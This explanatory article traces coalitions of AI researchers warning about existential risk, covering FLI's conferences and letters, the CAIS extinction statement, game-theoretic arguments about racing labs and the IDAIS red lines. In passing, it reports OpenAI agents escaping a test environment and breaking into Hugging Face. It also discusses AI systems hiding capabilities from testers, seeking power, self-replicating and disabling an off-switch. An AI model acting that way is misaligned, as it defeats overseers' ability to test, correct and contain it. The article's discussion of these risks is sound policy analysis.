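# Coalitions of AI researchers organising around existential risk from advanced AI: history and aims

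## What the coalitions are and what they fear

Since 2014, groups of AI researchers have warned that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Current and former employees of the leading AI companies joined them later, and in 2023 the heads of three of those companies signed such a warning. No single organisation runs these efforts. Participants sign letters, found non-profits, lobby legislators and raise money for elections, and they disagree about how likely disaster is and what would prevent it.

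The coalitions describe the danger as existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. That loss could include a world in which people survive but never again decide anything important. The danger would come from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the idea has circulated among researchers since then, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*.

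The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called frontier labs. Many of the people issuing the warnings expect these labs to reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work to build better AI systems, so each improvement may speed up the next. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that, on current trends and with enough computing power, an AI system could design and develop its own successor (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*).

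### The shared argument

The coalitions differ on a great deal, but most of them rely on the same five steps:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what people intend.
3. Competition discourages any one company from being careful.
4. A failure could be irreversible.
5. So companies and governments have to act together.

In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, gave the opening steps almost word for word to the broadcaster TVW. He said the field is aiming at AI "far smarter than all humans" and "we don't know how to do that safely".

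Geoffrey Irving has worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, at OpenAI, at Google DeepMind and as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the labs all have roughly the same plan. They train a model towards good character, use models to help supervise the training of stronger models, and watch the results closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but says nobody has a strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that still fall short of humans in many ways.

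Irving gives the example of a program that learns the board game Go by playing against a weak opponent that never improves. If it trains for long enough, it picks up habits that beat that opponent but lose badly to a strong player. A human supervisor marking the work of a superintelligence would be in the position of the weak opponent. Irving also recalls a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which the team had trained to answer factual questions without racism. When they trained it on poetry as well, this good behaviour did not carry over, and it would write racist verse.

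Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about how hard alignment is. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful than Irving when both worked at OpenAI. By Irving's account, Amodei already expected in 2018 or 2019 that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew.

In his summary, Reed, the interviewer, bases the claim about irreversible failure on a difference between capability and alignment work. When an experiment in making models more capable goes wrong, the developers get a weak model, notice, and try again. After a serious enough alignment failure, nobody may be able to try again. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50%, though he said he was not claiming precision. Scher cited a much lower figure, a median of about 10% in a survey of AI researchers.

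Sceptics mostly reject the step about irreversible failure, because they doubt that an AI system could overwhelm the rest of society. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling the AI through which people get their information. The research non-profit STABL takes advanced AI seriously but expects people and organisations to change slowly, which would limit how fast AI can transform anything. It wants societies to invest in defences and in the ability to recover when defences fail.

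STABL also disputes that recursive self-improvement leads to superintelligence by default. When its researchers had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers outright. This result is evidence about 2026 agents, and STABL plans to repeat the test as models improve.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has listed further points at which someone might doubt the argument for existential risk. In the Hear This Idea interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she asks whether superhuman systems would pursue goals strongly at all, whether those goals would be bad for people, and whether such systems would be much more powerful than humans working with AI tools. She still worries about the risk. Other critics, without addressing the technical argument, object that talk of doomsday distracts from more immediate harms and could lead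 to rules that favour the largest companies.

### Forms of organising

People who accept the argument have organised in at least five ways, and press coverage often runs them together.

- A statement is a short public text that people sign by name to show a shared view; an open letter is a statement addressed to someone. In the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that extinction from AI should rank as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
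- A staff coalition is a group of current or former frontier-lab employees acting together on a matter of safety, such as the employees behind Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 appeal to the US government.
- A campaign group has paid staff and seeks to change law, company conduct or public opinion. Encode AI, which helped to organise Pacing the Frontier, is one.
- Some former staff found research non-profits. Irving co-founded Resolution, which looks for mathematical and experimental evidence on whether the labs' alignment methods would still work on a superintelligence.
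- A political committee raises and spends money on elections. Public First, which two former members of the US Congress set up in 2025, backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Politicians founded it, not researchers.

People who sign a statement endorse its text without joining an organisation. They need not pay dues, attend meetings or support what the organisers do next, and may even run companies that other signatories want to restrain. People also sign the same statement for different reasons. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed Pacing the Frontier because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Some signatories are not public supporters, since 267 of the 1,134 entries in a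 copy of the list are anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

### Why each lab fears slowing alone

Most of the coalitions' demands follow from their argument about competition. The labs are under heavy commercial pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing share offerings that could break records. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the labs' position with that of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max when it was under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result.

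Two labs can both want to slow down and still both keep racing, as a small example shows. Suppose labs A and B each choose whether to slow or race, and each scores the outcomes from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The scores are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Labs A and B would both rather slow down together, for a payoff of 3 each, than race together, for 1 each. But if B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a name Axios applied to the AI labs in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

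Government rules are one way to change these incentives. If a government imposes a penalty worth 2 points on any lab that races, A's score for racing falls to 2 when B slows and to −1 when B races, so slowing is better for A in both cases. OpenAI argued in June 2026 that democratic governments should make decisions about pace, rather than any one lab.

An agreement between labs can be enough if the labs are sufficiently afraid of racing. Suppose each thinks that racing ahead alone is so dangerous that it scores only 2, not 4. Then A does best by slowing if B slows, and by racing if B races. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will slow. Slowing is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A should therefore slow whenever *p* is above one half. This requires no fine, but each lab needs good reason to trust the other, which is why such proposals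 focus on verification. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would let labs check that their rivals had slowed or stopped.

Neither remedy applies to a lab in another country. A US rule does not bind a Chinese company, and the same table could describe two governments instead of two labs. This is why there are calls for an international treaty, which Irving treats as the most ambitious of three levels of government action. At the first level, any government can build its own defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons. At the second, governments can press for a pause when a lab is close to a dangerous model. Training would stop for a set time or until a condition is met. A treaty, the third level, would slow several countries together for longer. Irving says it would need audits and inspections and would not affect everyone equally.

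Amodei thinks the most feasible international agreement is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. He thinks joint testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. A speed limit is a form of pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast AI capabilities advance, with or without a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, favours an agreement between the US and China to slow development. Even under his plan, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, change would feel faster than in any earlier period of history.

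Political support for any of this is uncertain. President Donald Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China. He has preferred a voluntary arrangement in which US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release.

### Could a lab simply stop?

No company has to train its next model, and some people who share the coalitions' fears think the talk of coordination makes it too easy for companies to continue. Irving partly agrees. Asked whether any one lab should slow down unilaterally, he called it "hard". But he thinks that fewer than ten people, including the labs' chief executives and a few national leaders, could slow AI development if they agreed to. In his view, a lab that slowed down alone would be taking a stand, and might make that agreement much more likely. He says that none of the chief executives wants to hear this, and that the argument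 for slowing only together is convenient for them.

He also thinks that stopping all new training would cost the economy less than people suppose. Businesses have barely learned to use the models they already have, so he expects growth would continue for years without new ones. He concedes that stronger models would add more growth.

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) notes more bluntly that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and that all are rich, powerful and used to getting difficult things done. She asks what exactly would stop them if they decided together to pause. Her argument is about a joint pause rather than stopping alone, but it weakens the same excuse.

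Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks all of this misreads the rivals. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of AI because too many of the players do not believe in the risks or do not care about them, and do not want to slow down. He said they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, and would find it easier to recruit. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left AI development. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and said he is not a neutral party.

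Amodei defends continuing to build the technology on related grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Amodei added in a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that where many actors can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends heavily on how they build it.

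The two-lab example shows where Irving and Karnofsky disagree. If the rival is also afraid, a lab that stops publicly can raise the rival's estimate of *p*, perhaps above one half. But if the rival would race regardless, stopping does little except take the lab out of the race.

Some evidence has emerged since Karnofsky spoke. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause. This suggests a lab can halt by itself, at least temporarily and after an alarming incident. In September, Altman and Musk both agreed with Amodei that development needed to slow, which is hard to reconcile with the view that rivals don't want to slow down. Anthropic also committed, without waiting for others, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said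 OpenAI would do the same. That gives Irving's view some support, though giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than going months without training.

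## How researchers first organised, 2014 to 2017

Scientists had organised around the dangers of their own work long before AI researchers did. In June 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists led by the physicist James Franck urged the US government to demonstrate the atomic bomb before using it on Japan. The government did not follow the advice, and later that year scientists in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn the public about nuclear weapons. In 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others published a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs could end the human race. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in private.

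The closest model for the AI organisers came from biology. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA that could carry it into gut bacteria. Berg stopped before putting the result into live bacteria because another scientist had raised concerns. In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some such experiments, and everyone observed it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California. They ended the moratorium and recommended safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health then made a condition of its funding.

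Katja Grace studied the 1975 Asilomar meeting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to find out whether preparing early for AI was unrealistically ambitious. She found that biologists had led the effort at Asilomar, whereas AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. Three of the five Asilomar organisers later won Nobel prizes for their science. The biologists also had a funder that could enforce their rules, while no public funder had that power over Google or Facebook.

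### The groups before 2014

Three small groups did much of the early work on existential risk from AI. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The cosmologist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012.

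None of these people was a computer science professor, and researchers in the field who shared their interest could be embarrassed about it. At a 2017 conference, a speaker described a postdoc who hid his work on AI safety from his professor, and later learned that the professor was secretly working on it too. The blogger Scott Alexander, who was in the audience, retold the story in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017).

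The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought the two sides together. Tallinn founded it in 2014 with Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and Viktoriya Krakovna, who later worked at DeepMind (EA Forum, *Future of Life Institute*). Speakers at its launch event at MIT that May included the Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek and the geneticist Ting Wu (Future of Life Institute, 2014). Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who ran the institute at first.

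### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a closed conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It admitted no press, and nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission. The organisers explained in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) that they wanted candid discussion. The rules would also have protected anyone who feared that colleagues would mock their interest in superintelligence.

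Five of the eleven people on the meeting's scientific organising committee worked in industry: DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Google, which already owned DeepMind, employed four of them. The other members were academics, including Tegmark and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had written the standard AI textbook with Norvig. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided funding and organisational support.

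The programme began with the effect of AI on jobs and the economy. Participants then discussed when human-level AI might arrive, and did not reach the session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" until the second afternoon. Bostrom and Elon Musk gave talks in it, and Yudkowsky sat on a panel with Legg. The last morning was about law and ethics. FLI used a similar mix of topics in 2017. Alexander thought it gave cautious researchers an excuse to come, because they could tell their friends they were there to hear about unemployment rather than to hear Musk speak about superintelligence.

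### Why the 2015 letter called for research

FLI published an open letter within a week of the conference. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The signatories recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". An attached document set out possible research, from computer security to economics and law. The letter itself goes no further than "potential pitfalls" and does not use the words "risk", "extinction" or "superintelligence".

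The organisers had called the conference to identify promising research directions. Tegmark later told IEEE Spectrum that he was not advocating slowing down work on more powerful AI. He wanted safety research to speed up as well.

The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. A researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could still agree that AI systems should do what people want, and an executive could sign without promising to stop anything. The signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) therefore include people who rarely agreed about the danger. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk and Stephen Hawking signed. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and Tom Dietterich, president of the main professional association for AI researchers, also signed. So did Yann LeCun,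 who ran Facebook's AI laboratory at the time and later dismissed fears of an AI takeover.

The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when *AI Magazine* printed it later in 2015, according to the magazine's editor, and FLI's counter has since reached 11,251. The magazine credits the letter to ten authors (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*). They are the first ten signatories on FLI's list, in the same order, so the credit is weak evidence of who drafted the text.

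### What Musk's money paid for

On 15 January 2015, FLI announced that Musk would give it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Musk cited the letter as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. He was already an adviser to CSER and had spoken in Puerto Rico.

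FLI invited applications from around the world and judged them by peer review. Most of the money was for technical AI research, and the rest for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015). The foundation Open Philanthropy added funds. FLI chose 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. It also set aside $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. That grant, worth about £1 million, went to FHI and CSER, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

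The grants gave university researchers a respectable way to start working on the subject. Grant winners who presented their work in 2017 included Dietterich, Percy Liang of Stanford and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon. Russell, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman, who were all on the Puerto Rico organising committee, also won grants and presented their work that year. Peer review may have been a real check on the awards, but some of the people who had called for the research also received money to do it.

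One line of research was value learning, which tries to get an AI system to work out what people want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a goal and the system learns behaviour that achieves it, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning the system observes behaviour and infers the goal. People often act against their own values, so the system can infer the wrong goal. Some researchers wanted systems that would remain uncertain about whether the goal they had inferred was correct.

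That uncertainty could make a system easier to switch off. Suppose an AI thinks a planned action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If a human who knows which case is true can switch it off in the bad one, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the AI does better by not disabling the switch. An AI that was certain the action was good would expect no benefit from keeping the switch.

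Scott Alexander reported on Slate Star Codex that technical researchers at the 2017 conference thought systems like this were possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up. He took this as support for starting safety research early, while the field could still incorporate the results.

### How the Asilomar principles were made

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, this time at Asilomar itself. About 150 people attended, according to IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director was there. The attendance list that Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, published for FLI has slightly more names. FLI wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision and, if so, to write it down. The work went in stages:

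1. The organisers read existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats, and listed the views they found on how to manage the technology.
2. They looked for overlap between these views and drafted a set of principles.
3. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees and revised the draft substantially.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the wording, added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one.
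5. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on each version.

Twenty-three of the proposed principles survived. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the source of the often-repeated 90% figure, reports that at least 90% of conference participants supported each one. It does not give the number of people who answered or the proposals that fell short.

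A 90% threshold favours uncontroversial wording. If 150 people vote, any 16 can block a principle. Alexander called most of the results "generic platitudes", though people still argued over them. A Harvard philosopher led a calm discussion at Alexander's lunch table, but Alexander heard that other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

The principles were more direct about superintelligence than the 2015 letter. In the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), the last five concern longer-term issues:

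- People should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus on them (principle 19).
- Advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth, and deserves matching care and resources (20).
- Planning and mitigation should be proportionate to the expected impact of the risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks" (21).
- AI systems designed for rapid recursive self-improvement or self-replication must be under strict safety and control measures (22).
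- Superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity, not one state or organisation (23).

None of the five rules out building superintelligence or asks anyone to delay it.

Two other principles concern racing. Under principle 5, AI teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Principle 18 opposes an arms race, but only in lethal autonomous weapons. Neither includes a penalty or a way to check on rivals. In the earlier example of two labs, principle 5 amounts to a recommendation that both slow down, but it does not change either lab's reasons to race.

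Participants discussed that problem, and Alexander thought it required regulation within countries and cooperation between them. But most attendees were American or European, and they realised they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers.

Some signatories had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with principle 19 but disliked its implication that superhuman AI might be close. He worried much more about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville also signed, and he argued for preparing for the worst case, as cryptographers do.

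The Future of Life Institute (FLI) presented the principles as a starting point. The organisers wrote in its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they hoped for "vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals". More than 1,500 people had signed by the end of January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), and FLI later counted 5,720 signatories. When the count was 3,542, about a third were AI or robotics researchers.

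### Industry at Asilomar and afterwards

Most of the leading companies had someone at Asilomar. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman came from DeepMind, Eric Schmidt and Norvig from Google, LeCun from Facebook and Andrew Ng from the Chinese company Baidu. Apple and IBM also had people there. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all attended, and Grace would later ask these four leaders what stopped them from pausing together. Amodei was then a researcher at OpenAI, which Altman and Musk had co-founded after the Puerto Rico meeting. Musk also helped sponsor the conference.

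Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object to this closeness. They argue that publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, while many of those behind the 2017 one had a financial interest in AI. Several organisers of the original DNA meetings attended a follow-up in 2000, where participants agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because of commercial conflicts of interest. Berg warned in 2008 that self-regulation would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

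Blue and Hogan also argue that the organisers gave the public no say and directed attention to speculative dangers instead of existing harms. The first complaint is hard to dispute, since only invited participants shaped the principles. The second is overstated, since superintelligence took up one afternoon of the main conference and the principles also cover privacy, explanations for court decisions and the sharing of economic gains. Blue and Hogan list Meredith Whittaker among the absent critics of AI, but she is on FLI's attendance list.

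Critics doubt that principles like those from Asilomar change what companies do, and cite Google's firing of the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The firings involved ethics research at one company, so they are only indirect evidence about the Asilomar principles. But the principles were voluntary and created no body to check whether anyone followed them.

Relations with industry later became more confrontational but never broke off completely. In 2023 FLI publicly asked all AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems, and in 2026 the organisers of one meeting excluded industry altogether. Yet Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which was far blunter than the 2015 letter. Conflict also arose within OpenAI between people on the Asilomar attendance list. In November 2023 board members Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley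 voted to dismiss Altman, who returned within days.

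## How researchers' statements are written and signed, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) became the first to ask companies to stop training a model, a request that was in neither the 2015 letter nor the Asilomar principles. Other researchers and non-profits soon drafted their own statements. They all had to weigh how specific to be, since fewer people will sign a definite demand, but companies can sign a vague one without changing what they do.

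### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asks all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose it. Their proposal allowed companies to keep selling their existing models.

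During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. Any system that followed the rules should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large computing clusters, fund safety research and make developers liable for harm.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign it, whereas participants at Asilomar had been able to rewrite the principles. The drafters cited OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and responded,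 "We agree. That point is now."

On 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to FLI's open letter. They included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. FLI's counter has since reached 31,810.

Some of the early signatures on the FLI letter were false. FLI had planned to keep the letter private until its release, but someone shared it on social media too soon, and people maliciously added others' names. FLI then tightened its checks and said the signatories at the top of the list were genuine. That assurance does not cover the many thousands of names further down, so the total is weaker evidence of support than the prominent names.

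It was also unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI suggested measuring the total computation used in a training run and pausing runs above some threshold. Inspectors could check such a limit, because very large runs need many specialised chips. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so other labs could not have known exactly where the limit was. Better training methods can also produce a stronger model with the same amount of computation.

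Many people objected that a pause would let rivals catch up. FLI replied that only a few developers could train such models, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up with them. It believed the labs would like a pause but felt they had to compete, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve this pressure. This matches the version of the two-lab example in which both labs are afraid of racing. The drafters asked for verification so that the labs could trust one another, but did not say who should do it.

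They also left open what would happen after six months. FLI acknowledged that the government measures would take longer, and nobody knew how to show that a powerful model was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Labs that took the standard literally might have had to stay paused for years. None of the leading labs paused, and Musk went on to found his own lab, xAI, as Dawn noted in 2026.

### The dispute over present harms

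The first work cited in the letter is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper argues that large language models produce likely sequences of words without understanding them and absorb the prejudices in their training text. A dispute over it led to Google's firing of Gebru and Mitchell.

The four authors objected within days, arguing in a joint reply that the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing and towards hypothetical ones. They said that companies were exploiting workers, taking other people's data to build their products, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They thought that describing the systems as "powerful digital minds" hid the responsibility of the people who build and deploy them. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose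 their training data and make clear when media was synthetic. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for AI output.

FLI denied that it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers among the problems that deserve attention, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. It said that concern about present harms and concern about existential risk were not mutually exclusive.

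The letter gives FLI some support. Its questions about propaganda and job losses come before its question about losing control of civilisation, and its proposals for audits, liability and watermarks would help with present harms too. But its main demand, a six-month pause on training, concerned only future models. It would not have changed anything for a worker labelling data for an existing model, or for someone treated unfairly because of one. The two sides could therefore agree on several measures and still disagree about what governments should do first. Neither side produced evidence on whether warnings about extinction reduce public attention to other harms.

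Some people on the two sides have since worked together. In October 2023, FLI and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter on US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. In March 2026, FLI helped coordinate *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which sets out 34 principles, including mandatory labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AI critic Meredith Whittaker, and Pause AI, a group that campaigns for a halt.

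### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested using a single sentence.

HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told the New York Times that the statement was short in order to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. Each added claim gives somebody a reason not to sign. If a researcher has a 90% chance of accepting any one claim, independently of the others, the chance of accepting all the claims in a ten-claim text is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The actual drop would be smaller, because researchers who accept one claim are more likely to accept the others.

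The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) explained its *Statement on AI Risk* in a preamble more than twice as long as the statement itself, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out. In the preamble, the organisers write that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to create common knowledge that many experts shared this concern. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. The postdoc and the professor who hid their safety work from each other both took the risk seriously, but neither knew that the other did. Each could have found out from a public list of names.

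The Center for AI Safety checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed at first, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, then the two most cited computer scientists, and several professors from Chinese universities. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also signed, though none of them had signed the pause letter. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

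The three chief executives could sign the sentence because it requires no particular action. It gives no probability of extinction and no date by which it might happen. A "global priority" could mean a pause, a new regulator or more safety research inside the same labs, so a chief executive could sign and still approve a larger training run.

Critics repeated the complaint about present harms, and some added that the warning served the companies' interests. Gebru objected that people who had poured billions of dollars into these companies were now raising the alarm. Hendrycks replied that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

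The suspicion about motives has lasted. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, a 2026 essay for Prospect magazine, describes extinction by AI as a story that the industry itself has imposed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, separates three versions of the charge:

- Companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful.
- They want to distract people from near-term harms.
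- They want rules that only large companies can satisfy, so that smaller rivals have to leave the market.

Alexander rejects all three. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the industry did not invent the fear, but companies may still benefit from it, since a belief can be both sincere and commercially useful.

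### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Participants at Asilomar in 2017 had noticed how few contacts they had among Chinese researchers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in October 2023, bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days to discuss the risks and agree on a text. Bengio and Russell convened them with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Participants sign the text after discussing it in person, and the public cannot add names online. This avoids false signatures but keeps the list short.

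The group's best-known text came from a meeting in Beijing. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 11 March, the scientists proposed five limits. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
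- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

The last limit protects the tests for the other four. If a model can hide its skill at designing weapons, it will pass a weapons test and its developers will release it.

The scientists wanted domestic regulation and international cooperation to enforce the limits. But inspectors cannot apply words such as "unduly" and "substantially" without a way to measure them, and the signatories had no power to commit their governments. A statement from Chinese scientists gives the US government a reason to expect restraint from China only if the Chinese government listens to them. Even so, the text shows that scientists from rival countries can agree on specific things to forbid, and later organisers built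 on it.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The next large campaign was the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the non-profit The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched it in September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines for AI that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

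A red line here is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, argued that countries must at least agree on what AI must never do, even if they cannot agree on what they want to do with it, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025).

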